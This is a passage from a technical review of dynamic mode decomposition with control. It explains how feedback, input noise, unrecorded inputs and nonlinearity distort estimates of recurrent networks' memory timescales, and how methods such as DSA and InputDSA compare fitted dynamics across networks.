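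Rank alone is a poor check with real data, because a little noise can make linearly dependent rows independent and give full rank to a recording that doesn't determine the split. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* replaces the rank condition with a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the stacked matrix. This bound limits how much the fit can amplify noise, but it is only meaningful once states and inputs have a similar scale. Truncating small singular values also limits noise amplification, but it can't recover information missing from the recording.

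More inputs don't necessarily help either. Huang and colleagues drove simulated, partly observed systems with one, three or five random inputs and tried to group the systems by their fitted matrices. Adding inputs improved grouping by intrinsic dynamics only modestly and worsened grouping by input-driven dynamics. One plausible reason is that each added input gives B another column to estimate from the same recording.

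### Inputs that follow the state

An input can vary a great deal and still be useless if the state determines it. Suppose a controller sets u(t) = k x(t). Substituting this into the model gives

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b k x(t) = (a + bk) x(t)

The recording depends on a and b only through the sum a + bk, so no method can separate them without further information. This is why Proctor and colleagues had to supply B in their first test, where the true values were a = 1.5 and b = 1, and k was −1. Every pair with a − b = 0.5 fits that recording perfectly, including a = 0.5 and b = 0, which describes a stable system that ignores its input.

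The pseudoinverse instead picks the pair on the line with the smallest norm, a = 0.25 and b = −0.25. Without input, the fitted system's activity shrinks by three quarters at each step, whereas the true system's grows by half. The fitted input also pushes the state in the wrong direction. Prediction error would not reveal these mistakes, because it is zero on this data and would be zero on new episodes with the same controller.

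Every acting agent is in a closed loop of this kind. Its hidden state determines its action, the action changes the environment or the agent's place in it, and the next observation reflects the change. In Redman's formulation the environment supplies the state s and the agent supplies the input:

s(t+1) = g(s(t), a(t))

a(t) = m(o(t))

Here a(t) is the action, o(t) is the observation and m is the policy. In the environments he studies, the agent observes the full state, so the policy is a feedback controller. In a study of the agent's own network, the hidden activity is the state and the observations are the input, but the feedback loop is the same.

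The problem is worst when the analyst counts the agent's previous action as part of its input. Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks to move a simulated fingertip to random targets with four muscles. Each network had 64 hidden units and received 12 numbers per step, including its own last action. It computed each muscle activation by passing a weighted sum of its hidden units through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Unless the simulator adds noise, four of the twelve inputs are therefore fixed functions of the previous hidden state, and DMDc stacks them with that same state.

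The sigmoid makes the relation slightly nonlinear. If the weighted sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a straight line plus an offset accounts for 98% of the variance of the sigmoid's output. The regression estimates the action's effect from the remaining 2%, so when the data are noisy, the estimate is about eight times as uncertain as it would be for an independent input of the same size.

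One way to check this is to regress each input on the state and measure how much of the input's variance remains. If the state predicts an input almost perfectly, the corresponding column of B is unreliable, and A may have absorbed some of that input's effect. The check is harder to pass with more recorded units, because the regression can use many more weighted sums of 64 units than of five principal directions.

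Several things can break the collinearity. Most modern policies, as Redman notes, choose actions at random from a distribution that the observation determines, and in the noise-free case even one random deviation is enough. Let the controlled system start at 4 and follow its controller for one step, with u = −4, so that the state moves to 2. The controller would now choose −2, but suppose that it chooses −1 instead, and the state stays at 2. The two transitions give

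4a − 4b = 2

2a − b = 2

and the only solution is the true pair, a = 1.5 and b = 1.

The environment can also supply the independent variation. An odour agent's turns affect what it smells, but the exact arrival time of the next odour packet can't be predicted from its hidden state. In the fingertip task, the random targets provide this variation. A strongly nonlinear policy, such as one that switches abruptly between pushing left and right, also helps. All of these sources tend to shrink as training succeeds, because a skilled agent acts less randomly and often keeps its surroundings more predictable. The same method can therefore be more reliable at recovering the matrices of one agent than those of another with a different level of skill.

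An experimenter with an artificial agent can do better by injecting inputs. They can add small random perturbations to the observations during ordinary episodes, or break the feedback loop entirely by feeding the network observations from another agent's episode, which the network's actions can't influence. Replaying the agent's own observations from the same starting state would add no information, because a deterministic network would repeat the original recording. However, another agent's observations may push a nonlinear network into states it never visits when it controls its own agent.

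Control engineers have long had to work with data recorded under feedback, because switching off the controller of a chemical plant or an aircraft may be unsafe. Much of their work concerns random disturbances. If the analyst records the whole state and each disturbance is independent of the state and input before it, ordinary least squares still gives the right answer with a long recording, provided that the input doesn't follow the state exactly. But feedback biases the estimates from subspace methods, which reconstruct an unrecorded state from past and future data. It carries each disturbance into later inputs, so these inputs become correlated with the noise that the method has to remove.

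van der Veen, van Wingerden and colleagues (2013), in *Closed-loop subspace identification methods*, review algorithms designed for this situation and trace the main ones to a common origin in autoregressive modelling. An autoregressive model predicts the next measurement from a long run of earlier measurements and inputs. Whatever it fails to predict is new at that step, so it is uncorrelated with earlier inputs even when there is feedback. The algorithms use such a model to build a state estimate that feedback does not bias. Mercère (2013), in *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification*, covers regression-based versions for systems with and without feedback.

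Closed-loop methods are relevant to the study of agents because Huang and colleagues base their Subspace DMDc on N4SID and PO-MOESP, two algorithms from 1994 whose standard forms assume that inputs do not depend on past noise. Violating this assumption probably matters less in a deterministic artificial network than in a brain, since the network's only noise is the error of the linear model. Closed-loop methods remove the bias that feedback causes, but they still need some independent variation in the input, so they fail on a recording in which the input follows the state exactly.

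### Inputs measured with error

DMDc treats the recorded input as exact. If the recording contains u(t) + e(t) instead, where e is independent random noise, the fit underestimates the input's effect and shifts part of it into A. Huang and colleagues derive formulas for a system with one state variable and one input. Write V_x and V_u for the variances of the state and the true input, C for their covariance, and V_e for the variance of the noise. With

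D = V_x (V_u + V_e) − C²

the estimates in a long recording are

â = a + b C V_e / D

b̂ = b (V_x V_u − C²) / D

The noise increases the variance of the recorded input but doesn't change how the input covaries with the state or the next state, so least squares gives a smaller b̂. The state is correlated with the true input and doesn't contain this noise, so the fit also uses the state as a proxy for the input, which changes â.

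Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and the true values are a = 0.5 and b = 1. Then D is 1.75, and the formulas give â ≈ 0.79 and b̂ ≈ 0.43. The fit underestimates the input's direct effect by more than half and gives a timescale of about 4 steps instead of 1.4.

The slowly varying input from the discussion of DMD's bias makes matters worse. There, a was 0.5 and neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9. With b = 1 and an input variance of 1, the variance of the state is 3.52 and the covariance is 1.64. The formulas then give:

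| Noise variance | Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Implied timescale (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 22 |
| Unlimited | 0.97 | 0 | 28 |

The last row is the value that DMD gives with no input. As noise in the recorded input increases, the result moves gradually from the DMDc value to the DMD value. A reactive network with a badly measured input can therefore look as if it has memory. Even noise with a tenth of the input's variance raises the apparent timescale by more than half.

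The error in a has the same sign as bC. It is positive when the input tends to push the state further in its current direction, as lingering odour does. When the input opposes the state, as a correcting controller would, the error is negative and the state seems to decay faster than it does. If the covariance in the first example were −0.5, the estimate of a would be 0.21.

Huang and colleagues saw the effect in larger systems too. As they added more noise to the inputs of simulated nonlinear systems and of the networks trained on the fingertip task, the singular values of B shrank towards zero and the real parts of A's eigenvalues grew.

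For an artificial network, the remedy is to save the exact values the network receives at each step, after any scaling or clipping. An odour concentration read from the simulator is a poor substitute if the agent's sensor distorts it before it reaches the network.

In a brain, the exact input is rarely available. If the experimenter knows the noise variance, for instance from repeated measurements of the same stimulus, subtracting it from the variance of the recorded input corrects both formulas. Otherwise, the experimenter can add a little more noise to the recorded input and repeat the fit. If the eigenvalues of A move noticeably, the existing noise probably moved them too.

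### Inputs that nobody recorded

Often nobody has recorded the input. An analyst can try to infer it from the states, but the problem has no unique answer without further assumptions. For example, setting A to zero and letting the "input" equal the next state reproduces any recording perfectly. To rule out this trivial solution, the analyst has to restrict what the input may look like.

In *Unsupervised learning of control signals and their encodings in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Fieseler, Zimmer and Kutz (2020) inferred the input from whole-brain recordings of a worm with 302 neurons. They required the input to be sparse, meaning zero at most time steps, so that it accounts for occasional abrupt changes and linear dynamics have to explain the long stretches in between. Sparsity suits the worm because its neural activity only occasionally switches between a few recognisable states, such as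 crawling forward, reversing and turning.

Fieseler's doctoral thesis, *Control Theory for C. elegans Calcium Imaging Dynamics* (2020), describes the procedure and its results in more detail. The algorithm makes a set of candidate signals sparser over many iterations. A signal's quality depends on its highest autocorrelation across those iterations, which measures how strongly its values at different times are related. Finally, the algorithm fits an ordinary DMDc model with the learned signals as inputs.

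Experts had labelled the worms' behavioural states, so the learned signals could be checked against known onsets. Across 15 recordings, the algorithm consistently found the onsets of reversals, dorsal turns and ventral turns, but it never found the onset of forward movement at a statistically significant level. Some of the other signals matched no known behaviour, and Fieseler considers at least one of them almost entirely noise.

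The inputs clearly improved the model. Without them, a linear model generally reproduced the neural activity less well than a straight line through each neuron's record. Inputs derived from the experts' labels fit significantly better than the learned ones in every group of neurons, so the inference missed useful information even where it worked.

The sparsity assumption has a serious weakness when the goal is to measure memory. The reactive unit described earlier had activity of 1, 1.05, 1.01 and 0.96 only because the odour faded slowly, so the true explanation needs a nonzero input at every step. But A = 0.95 with inputs of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 reproduces the same activity, and a method that favours sparse inputs will select it because nearly all of the input is a single pulse. The method then wrongly attributes the odour's persistence to memory in the network. Sparse inference is trustworthy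 only when the true inputs are brief, which we can't confirm from the recorded states.

An inferred control signal can also come from within the system. Fieseler defines control signals as the parts of a recording that the chosen model can't explain. When he applied this definition to a simulated spiking neuron, the algorithm identified the abrupt reset after each spike as a control signal, although the reset is part of the neuron's own dynamics. When he added a varying external current, the algorithm merged the current and the reset into one signal.

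The worm's control signals may partly reflect the same limitation. Morrison, Fieseler and Kutz (2021), in *Nonlinear Control in the Nematode C. elegans*, point out that a linear model can't have several separate resting states. If the worm's brain settles into one pattern for forward movement and another for reversal, a linear model needs outside input to switch between them, whether or not the brain does. They proposed a nonlinear model with control signals. Voina, Brunton and Kutz (2024), in *Deep Generative Modeling for Identification of Noisy, Non-Stationary Dynamical Systems*, judged that the sparse linear model matched the data only weakly and that nonlinear terms were necessary. Kutz co-authored both of these papers and the one that introduced the linear model.

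### Switching the input off

The experimenter can avoid guessing by running an artificial network without input. *Steady state programming of controlled nonlinear systems via deep dynamic mode decomposition* (Hasnain, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-stage fit for when such runs exist. The analyst estimates A from the unforced runs, then holds it fixed while estimating B from runs with input. The paper applies this to synthetic biology, where the input might be a chemical added to a colony of bacteria, but the procedure is general.

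Estimating A from an unforced run first resolves the feedback example that the joint fit could not. Without the controller, the state goes from 4 to 6 to 9, so a is 1.5. With the controller, the state goes from 4 to 2 while the input is −4. The intrinsic dynamics alone would have taken it to 6, so the input accounts for the difference of −4, and b is 1. The unforced run has no input, so mismeasured or omitted inputs cannot affect the estimate of A either. Errors in the recorded input can still affect B in the second stage.

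The unforced runs have to cover the state space because, without input, the starting states supply all the variation. This is easy in software, where the experimenter can set the hidden state directly. For a linear system with 64 variables, a single step from each of 64 linearly independent starting states determines A. A network with an offset in its update rule needs one more starting state and a row of ones in the fit.

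Zero may not be a sensible input for a trained agent. To an odour agent, it would mean still air with no smell, which an agent trained in wind may never have encountered. The effective recurrence of a tanh network changes with the activity of its units, so the A fitted to zero-input runs could differ from the one that governs the agent's behaviour in a plume. Holding the input at a typical value, such as a steady wind without odour, and treating its effect as an offset keeps the network closer to its normal range. Starting runs from states reached in real episodes also helps.

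## Nonlinear networks and the linear model

The failures described so far occur even in linear systems, and better recordings or experiments would fix them. A tanh network poses a further problem because no single A and B describe it exactly. Good recordings still determine the best-fitting pair, but that pair may be a poor guide to how long the network's memory lasts or how it responds to input.

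### Koopman operators with inputs

The original Koopman operator acts on measurements of the state alone. In their 2016 paper, Proctor and colleagues let the measurements depend on the input as well. If the system follows x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), the extended operator is

(Kg)(x, u) = g(F(x, u), *)

where the star stands for the next input. The system's equations determine the next state but not the next input, so the analyst has to choose what the star means. If the input has dynamics of its own, K can predict the next input along with the next state. If the input is an unpredictable disturbance, the analyst sets the star to zero.

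Proctor and colleagues tried the first option on a linear system with eigenvalues 0.1 and 1.5. The fitted matrix had an extra row that predicted the next input. When the input decayed by 1% per step, this row contained the correct factor of 0.99. With random input, the row was meaningless, but A and B were still correct.

The measurements can be functions of the state, functions of the input, or mixed terms such as the product xu. DMDc uses only the raw coordinates of the state and the input.

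Korda and Mezić (2018), in *Linear predictors for nonlinear dynamical systems*, instead treat the whole future sequence of inputs as part of the state. At each step, the first input drops out of the sequence and the others move up one place. Nothing then enters from outside, so the ordinary Koopman operator applies. The sequence is infinite, but a practical model can keep a list ψ(x) of functions of the state together with the current input:

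ψ(x(t+1)) ≈ Aψ(x(t)) + Bu(t)

With ψ(x) = x, this is DMDc. In *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition of Control-affine Systems*, Abudia, Rosenfeld and Kamalapurkar (2025) say the lifted version predicts well but note that its eigenvalues are not guaranteed to converge to the true ones. This is a serious limitation for measuring memory, because the timescales come from the eigenvalues.

Another approach holds the input constant. As Rosenfeld and Kamalapurkar (2021) explain in *Dynamic Mode Decomposition with Control Liouville Operators*, a system with a constant input has an ordinary Koopman operator, so a range of input levels gives a family of operators. An odour agent would have one operator for clean moving air and another for steady odour. The dynamics can then change with the input, whereas DMDc uses the same A for every input.

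### Lifting the state and the input

Lifting works well if the added functions also evolve linearly. In one example from Proctor and colleagues, the second state variable depends on the square of the first, x₁². Adding x₁² to the state makes the system exactly linear, because x₁² changes at a rate proportional to its own value. This holds only if the input acts on the second variable alone.

The simple system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) shows what happens when the input reaches the squared variable. Suppose that an analyst adds x² to the state. Squaring the rule gives

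x(t+1)² = 0.25x(t)² + x(t)u(t) + u(t)²

If the fit uses only u as its input, it has no terms for xu or u². When neighbouring inputs are similar, both of these tend to be large when x² is large, so least squares attributes part of their effect to x². The results below are for a long recording with a normally distributed input that has mean zero and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps. The fits include a row of ones.

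| Input terms in the fit | Coefficient of x² | Implied timescale (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.93 | 14 |
| u and u² | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| u, u² and xu | 0.25 | 0.7 |

DMDc without lifting would have described this system exactly. Lifting only the state adds a slow eigenvalue of 0.93 that is unrelated to the system's memory. Adding the squared input removes only part of the error, because the model still lacks the product xu.

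Liu, Kundu and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Using Koopman Gramians*, include mixed terms and prove a condition under which they drop out. The theorem applies to systems in which state and input make separate contributions, x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + g(u(t)), as they do here, but it also requires the mixed terms to remain independent functions of the state when the input is zero. The product xu is zero for every state when the input is zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it. They also show that an analyst can count the mixed terms as part of the input. A then describes the unforced system, but the "input" includes terms that depend on the state.

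Adding a function can also make forecasts fail when the model has to predict that function's next value. Proctor and colleagues show this with an epidemic model in which new infections depend on the product of the susceptible and infected populations, SI. Using SI only to help predict the susceptible, infected and recovered populations gave correct forecasts. When the model also had to predict SI, it needed further products that it lacked, such as S²I and SI², and its forecasts failed after training on 200 snapshots. The successful version is less useful for measuring memory because its state matrix has three rows and four columns, and so has no eigenvalues. Longer forecasts also require recalculating SI at every step.

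Delay embedding avoids choosing functions by stacking the last several measurements. In a nonlinear network, each state is already a nonlinear function of the state before it, so the stack contains nonlinear terms that nobody had to select. Delays can also make up for unrecorded variables. Suppose that an odour drives one unit, which in turn drives a second:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)

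If the analyst records only x₂, eliminating x₁ gives

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) − 0.25x₂(t−1) + u(t−1)

Two successive measurements and the previous input therefore predict x₂ exactly. An analyst who stacks the measurements but supplies only the current input u(t) omits the previous input, which is the only input the prediction needs. If the inputs are independent from step to step, the fitted B then approaches zero, as if the odour had no effect. Stacking the inputs along with the measurements prevents this.

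Delays help less when the system is linear and the analyst has recorded its whole state. The current state is then a weighted sum of the previous state and the previous input, so stacking all three creates redundant rows.

### Inputs that change the memory

A single tanh unit shows why an additive model can fail even with complete data:

h(t+1) = tanh(wh(t) + vu(t))

A small change in the input changes the next state by v(1 − tanh²(wh + vu)) times that amount. This multiplier is v when the argument of tanh is 0 and about 0.07v when it is 2. Saturation weakens the effect of the previous state in the same proportion, so a strong input reduces both the unit's response to further input and its memory of its previous state.

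If two copies of the unit with w = 0.9 start at 0 and 0.5 and receive no input, they move to 0 and 0.42, so most of the difference between them remains. If both receive an input with vu = 2, they move to 0.964 and 0.985, and the difference falls to 0.02. In DMDc's model, a shared input cancels out of the difference, which is multiplied by A at each step with or without input. No single value of A can match both cases, because the difference is multiplied by 0.84 without the input and by 0.04 with it.

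A single fit gives one set of coefficients for all such cases. If the state and input were jointly normal with mean zero, least squares would return w and v, each multiplied by the average of 1 − tanh². This average is 0.61 when the argument of tanh has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.36 when it has a standard deviation of 2. Input strong enough to raise the standard deviation from 1 to 2 would reduce both fitted coefficients by about 40%, even though the weights stayed the same. Real hidden states aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide. But the same odour agent could well appear to have a shorter memory in a dense plume than in a sparse one.

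An analyst who has the weights can move the input outside the tanh by recording its argument, z(t) = Rh(t−1) + Wu(t) + b, instead of the hidden state. The update rule becomes

z(t+1) = R tanh(z(t)) + Wu(t+1) + b

Now the input is purely additive and its true matrix is W. The recurrence is still nonlinear, so the fitted A remains an approximation.

Networks with gates make the input's effect on memory explicit. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a forget gate, which multiplies each stored value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input. A simplified version is

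x(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.4u(t))x(t)

where u is randomly 1 or −1. The unit keeps 90% of its activity in the first case and 10% in the second. With starting states spread evenly around zero, DMDc gives a = 0.5 and b = 0 in a large sample. The average retention is right, but the input seems to do nothing, when in fact it determines how much the unit remembers.

A bilinear model adds products of inputs and states:

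x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Σ uᵢ(t)Nᵢx(t)

Each matrix Nᵢ describes how input i changes the state's own dynamics. The fit is still a least-squares problem, with the products as extra rows of Ω, and in the gate example it recovers both 0.5 and 0.4. The model is much larger, however. With 64 units and three inputs there are 192 products, so Ω grows from 67 rows to 259, while a 300-step episode provides only 299 transitions. Reducing the state to eight directions first leaves 35 rows.

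Control-affine models are more general. In continuous time they have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where the drift f describes change without input, and g describes the effect of the input in each state. Both can be nonlinear, but doubling the input must double its immediate effect. For any smooth measurement of such a system, the chain rule splits the rate of change into a part that depends only on the state and a part proportional to the input, which is why lifted bilinear models suit these systems. According to Abudia and colleagues, Strässer and others used such a model in 2024 to design a controller with guaranteed stability within a suitable region, provided the data were rich enough. In discrete time, terms such as u² can appear, as in the squared example, and Strässer's group had earlier handled the separation by a first-order approximation.

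Abudia and colleagues estimate f and g separately, using an operator that Rosenfeld and Kamalapurkar introduced. Applied to a measurement of the state, this operator returns the rate at which the drift changes the measurement and the additional rate per unit of each input. A trajectory's total displacement equals the integral of f(x) + g(x)u along it, so each recorded trajectory constrains f and g without requiring derivative estimates, which are sensitive to noise. The method fits these constraints with functions built from kernels, which measure the similarity between states.

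Abudia and colleagues tested the method on a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, in which the strength of the input varied with position. They used 225 one-second trajectories from a grid of starting points, each driven by a sum of 15 sine waves. The errors in f and g were around 10⁻⁴ over the central part of the grid. The estimated g varied slightly with velocity, although the true g doesn't. The simulation had no measurement noise. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover this example, because it assumes polynomials and the true g contains a sine function. This is a good result on a small system, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a network with 64 hidden units. A tanh network also isn't control-affine in its hidden state, because the input is inside the tanh.

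### Inputs that change the regime

An input can also change which states are stable. With w = 1.5 and no input, a tanh unit has two stable resting states, at about 0.86 and −0.86. It can stay in either indefinitely, so its state can store the sign of an earlier input. A steady positive input with vu above about 0.21 removes the negative resting state. At vu = 0.5, the unit settles near 0.96, where only 12% of a small disturbance survives each step. A fit to small fluctuations around this state would give a timescale of about half a step, even though the undriven unit can store one bit indefinitely.

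In large networks, input can change the activity from chaotic to regular. In *Stimulus-dependent suppression of chaos in recurrent neural networks*, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2010) analysed random networks that are chaotic without input and found that a sufficiently strong oscillating input eliminates the chaos. The required strength depends on the input's frequency and is lowest at an intermediate frequency. In the chaotic regime, tiny differences between two copies of a network grow, while under strong input they die out. An A fitted to the driven activity could therefore describe stable decay, which would be badly wrong for the same network without input.

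A suitable model can sometimes recover a system's undriven dynamics from data recorded under drive. In *Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos*, Zeng, Linot and Graham (2022) trained a neural ODE on data from a chaotic system that received random inputs throughout. In this nonlinear model, a neural network computes the rate of change from the current state and input, so the model can represent dynamics that vary with both. After training, they set the model's input to zero and compared it with the undriven system. The forecasts agreed for about 1 to 1.5 Lyapunov times, where a Lyapunov time is the timescale on which small errors grow in a chaotic system. The model also reproduced the statistics of the undriven activity well, with slightly stretched timing.

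### Two applications to nonlinear systems

Zeng and colleagues also fitted DMDc to the same data, and here the linear model failed. They simulated the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a common stand-in for turbulent flow, at 64 points with four jets as inputs, and collected 40,000 transitions under random jet activity. They trained one reinforcement-learning agent inside the DMDc model and another inside the neural ODE. Each agent had to reduce the energy the system dissipated and the power needed to drive it.

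The agent trained on DMDc quickly reached low values in its model, but when it controlled the real equation, the values were worse than the average without control. The agent had learned to exploit behaviour that existed only in the linear model. The agent trained on the neural ODE brought the real system to a steady, low-dissipation state from all 15 test starting points, usually within about 150 time units.

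Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to linearity. Without input, a linear model can settle to a point or keep oscillating at fixed frequencies over a long period, but it can't produce sustained chaos. The comparison used unlifted coordinates and showed the DMDc agent's failure from a single starting point, so it doesn't rule out every lifted model. It was also a harsh test, because reinforcement learning searches for actions that score well under the model, including those that do so only because the model is wrong. An analyst who only wants to compare timescales doesn't exploit the model's errors in this way, but also won't get such an obvious warning when it is wrong.

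Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) use DMDc in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* to estimate how much a trained recurrent network's errors could grow when its inputs differ from the training data. Their network, a two-layer LSTM with 128 units per layer, predicts a building's electricity use over the next 24 hours from the previous 96. They fit a separate A and B to each layer, without lifting. The second layer receives the first layer's hidden state as input, so its input-driven dynamics come from within the network. They then combine the matrices into one model of the whole network.

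The model represents the shift in the data as a disturbance added to the input. Termehchi and colleagues calculate the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the model can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. The norm times the size of the disturbance gives an upper limit on the change in the hidden state, and further assumptions about the output and the error measure turn that into a limit on the change in prediction error. For a model with one state variable and a between 0 and 1, the norm is |b|/(1 − a). With b = 1, it is 10 when a = 0.9 and 20 when a = 0.95, so a small error in an eigenvalue near 1 can double the limit.

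The limit is proved for the linear model, and its formula has no term for the difference between that model and the LSTM. Termehchi and colleagues argue that the raw coordinates are rich enough measurements because they include every state variable. Including them all lets the analyst read the state from the model, but it doesn't make the next state a linear function of the current one. An LSTM's gates multiply stored values by factors that depend on the input, and DMDc can only average over these factors. If the LSTM is more sensitive to disturbances in some states than the average, the resulting change could exceed the limit. For very large disturbances, the limit may instead be far too high, because an LSTM's hidden values stay between −1 and 1.

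### Checking a fit against the network's equations

An analyst with a trained network's weights can calculate its local dynamics directly. Differentiating the tanh update rule gives two matrices of partial derivatives, called Jacobians:

∂h(t)/∂h(t−1) = D(t)R

∂h(t)/∂u(t) = D(t)W

Here D(t) is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − hᵢ(t)². The Jacobians are local versions of A and B, exact for very small changes around the recorded activity. To trace a small input change at time k forward to time t, the analyst multiplies D(k)W by each later state Jacobian in turn. The fitted model replaces this product with Aᵗ⁻ᵏB, which depends only on the elapsed time.

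Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, use the equations to find states in which a network would stay still. Adapted to the update rule here, their method fixes the input at a value u* and searches for states that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h, u*) − h‖²

where F is the update rule. A fixed point has q = 0, and a small positive minimum marks a place where the network moves slowly. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point show which disturbances fade and which grow. In a network trained to remember three bits, Sussillo and Barak found stable fixed points for all eight combinations, with unstable points between them that helped to explain how the network switched memories. Because a linear model can't have several separate resting states, it can't represent this kind of memory.

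A network whose input keeps changing may never come near a fixed point, and the analyst has to decide which constant inputs to use when looking for one. Jacobians can be computed at every state the network visits, but a 300-step episode produces hundreds of pairs of matrices that have to be summarised. DMDc provides one pair, weighted towards the states and inputs that occur most often, but loses information about separate resting states, gating, and changes in sensitivity.

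For an artificial network, comparing A with the average state Jacobian over the recorded steps shows whether the fit reflects typical local dynamics. The spread of the individual Jacobians also matters, because if 90% of a disturbance along some direction remains in clean air and 10% remains during a whiff, an average of 50% may describe neither condition.

Runs with the input switched off or held constant can be used to estimate A, or to test an A fitted to ordinary episodes. With zero input, the network's activity should follow Aᵏx(0), plus the contribution of any fitted offset, over many steps. A more direct test is to run two copies of the network from different starting states with identical inputs. If the additive model is right, the difference between their states after k steps is Aᵏ times the initial difference, whatever the shared input, because the B terms cancel.

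The analyst should test A and B together on episodes excluded from the fit. The model should receive only the first state and the recorded inputs, then run for many steps without correction. One-step predictions can look accurate simply because the state changes little between steps. If consecutive values of a variable have a correlation of 0.97, predicting no change already accounts for 94% of its variance. The model therefore has to beat that baseline, and ideally a DMD fit without inputs as well. Because the agent's actions affect its later inputs, some test episodes should use inputs that those actions didn't produce.

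## Comparing the split between two networks, 2023–2025

Suppose that two agents each have a fitted A and B that pass such tests. Subtracting one A from the other looks like the obvious way to compare their memories, but the units of a trained network have no common order. Take a network with two units that don't affect each other. The first keeps 90% of its activity at each step and receives odour with a weight of 1. The second keeps 20% and has an odour weight of 2. A network with the same two units in the opposite order behaves identically, yet

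A₁ − A₂ = diag(0.7, −0.7)

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is zero everywhere else.

Reordering the units is enough to align the networks here, but separately trained networks need a more general transformation, because one may spread a pattern over many units while another concentrates it in a few. Truncation makes alignment harder, since the SVD gives each network its own axes with arbitrary signs. Comparing eigenvalues requires no alignment, but it leaves out B and so doesn't show how the input reaches each mode.

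### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which searches for the rotation that brings one network's A as close as possible to the other's. Whatever mismatch remains is the distance:

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖CA₁Cᵀ − A₂‖

The minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices C (those with CᵀC = I), which include rotations, reflections and reorderings of the units. From here on, "rotation" means any of the three. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. C appears twice because A takes one state and returns another. Cᵀ converts a state of the second network into the first network's coordinates, A₁ advances it by one step, and C converts the result back.

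DSA fits each A by DMD on delay-embedded activity, without inputs, and truncates both fits to the same rank so that the matrices have the same size.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks that had learned to remember three bits, a task that networks of different designs solve with the same arrangement of fixed points. A classifier could easily identify the networks' architectures from the shapes of their trajectories, but it did little better than chance with DSA distances. These distances were close to zero, as they should be if the networks share the same dynamics. All 240 networks received the same 64 input sequences in the test, so differences in input could not have affected the result.

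They also use an angular version of the distance, which divides out the overall size of each matrix. It is suited to comparing the pattern of the dynamics but not memory. For example, the angle between two single units that keep 50% and 90% of their activity at each step is zero, although their timescales are 1.4 and 9.5 steps.

DSA is slow because C appears twice in the formula, which leaves no general closed-form solution. Ostrow and colleagues used a gradient search of about 200 steps, which took between 30 seconds and a few minutes per comparison on a graphics processor. The 240 networks form 28,680 pairs, so comparing them one after another would take about ten days at 30 seconds each. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same objective but replaces the step that restores C to an exact rotation after every update, a step that can take up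 most of the running time. It also chooses the rank automatically, but it still has no input matrix.

### Equal networks under different inputs

DSA fits A without the input, so DMD's bias also affects the distance. For a unit that keeps 50% of its activity at each step, DMD estimates 0.5 under an input that is independent from step to step, but 0.97 under the slowly varying input described earlier. DSA would therefore put two identical units 0.47 apart if each received a different one of these inputs.

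Delay embedding doesn't solve the problem. If a unit keeps a fraction a of its activity and its input has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring steps, its activity follows

x(t+1) = (a + ρ)x(t) − aρx(t−1) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is the unpredictable part of the input. A fit with two delays therefore has the eigenvalues a and ρ. It finds both numbers but can't tell which belongs to the unit and which to the input. Exchanging the two values gives the same fit, so DSA can report a distance of zero between two units with very different memories.

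Inputs can also hide differences between networks from methods that compare the shapes of trajectories. Ostrow and colleagues used three types of network with different dynamics and tuned the inputs of two of them until the average trajectories of all three matched. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that a distance based on average trajectories cannot distinguish such systems. DSA separated the three types almost perfectly, but only because the networks had internal noise, which produced fluctuations around each average that depended on the network's own dynamics. A trained network without noise produces no such fluctuations.

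### Aligning the responses to input

InputDSA, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2025, starts from a fit that includes the input. This fit can come from DMDc or from Subspace DMDc, a variant for partly observed systems. (*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* uses plain DMDc.) InputDSA then builds a controllability matrix for each network:

K = [B, AB, A²B, ..., Aᵀ⁻¹B]

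In this formula, T is the number of steps, not a transpose, and usually equals the number of state variables. The first block, B, contains the states one step after a unit pulse in each input, and AB contains the states one step later. K therefore contains the fitted network's responses to pulses. With 64 state variables, three inputs and T = 64, it has 64 rows and 192 columns.

Rotating the state by C changes A to CACᵀ and B to CB. Each block AᵏB then becomes CAᵏB, because every inner Cᵀ meets a C and cancels, so K as a whole becomes CK. C now appears only once, and the alignment becomes an orthogonal Procrustes problem, the standard task of rotating one set of points onto another. The joint distance is

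joint = min ‖CK₁ − K₂‖²

Expanding the square shows why no search is necessary:

‖CK₁ − K₂‖² = ‖K₁‖² + ‖K₂‖² − 2 trace(CK₁K₂ᵀ)

Only the last term depends on C. If the SVD of K₂K₁ᵀ is USVᵀ, the trace is largest at

C* = UVᵀ

and its largest value is the sum of the singular values in S. For the two networks with swapped units, C* is exactly the matrix that swaps them back, and the joint distance is zero.

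The same rotation then gives a separate score for each matrix:

state distance = ‖C*A₁C*ᵀ − A₂‖²

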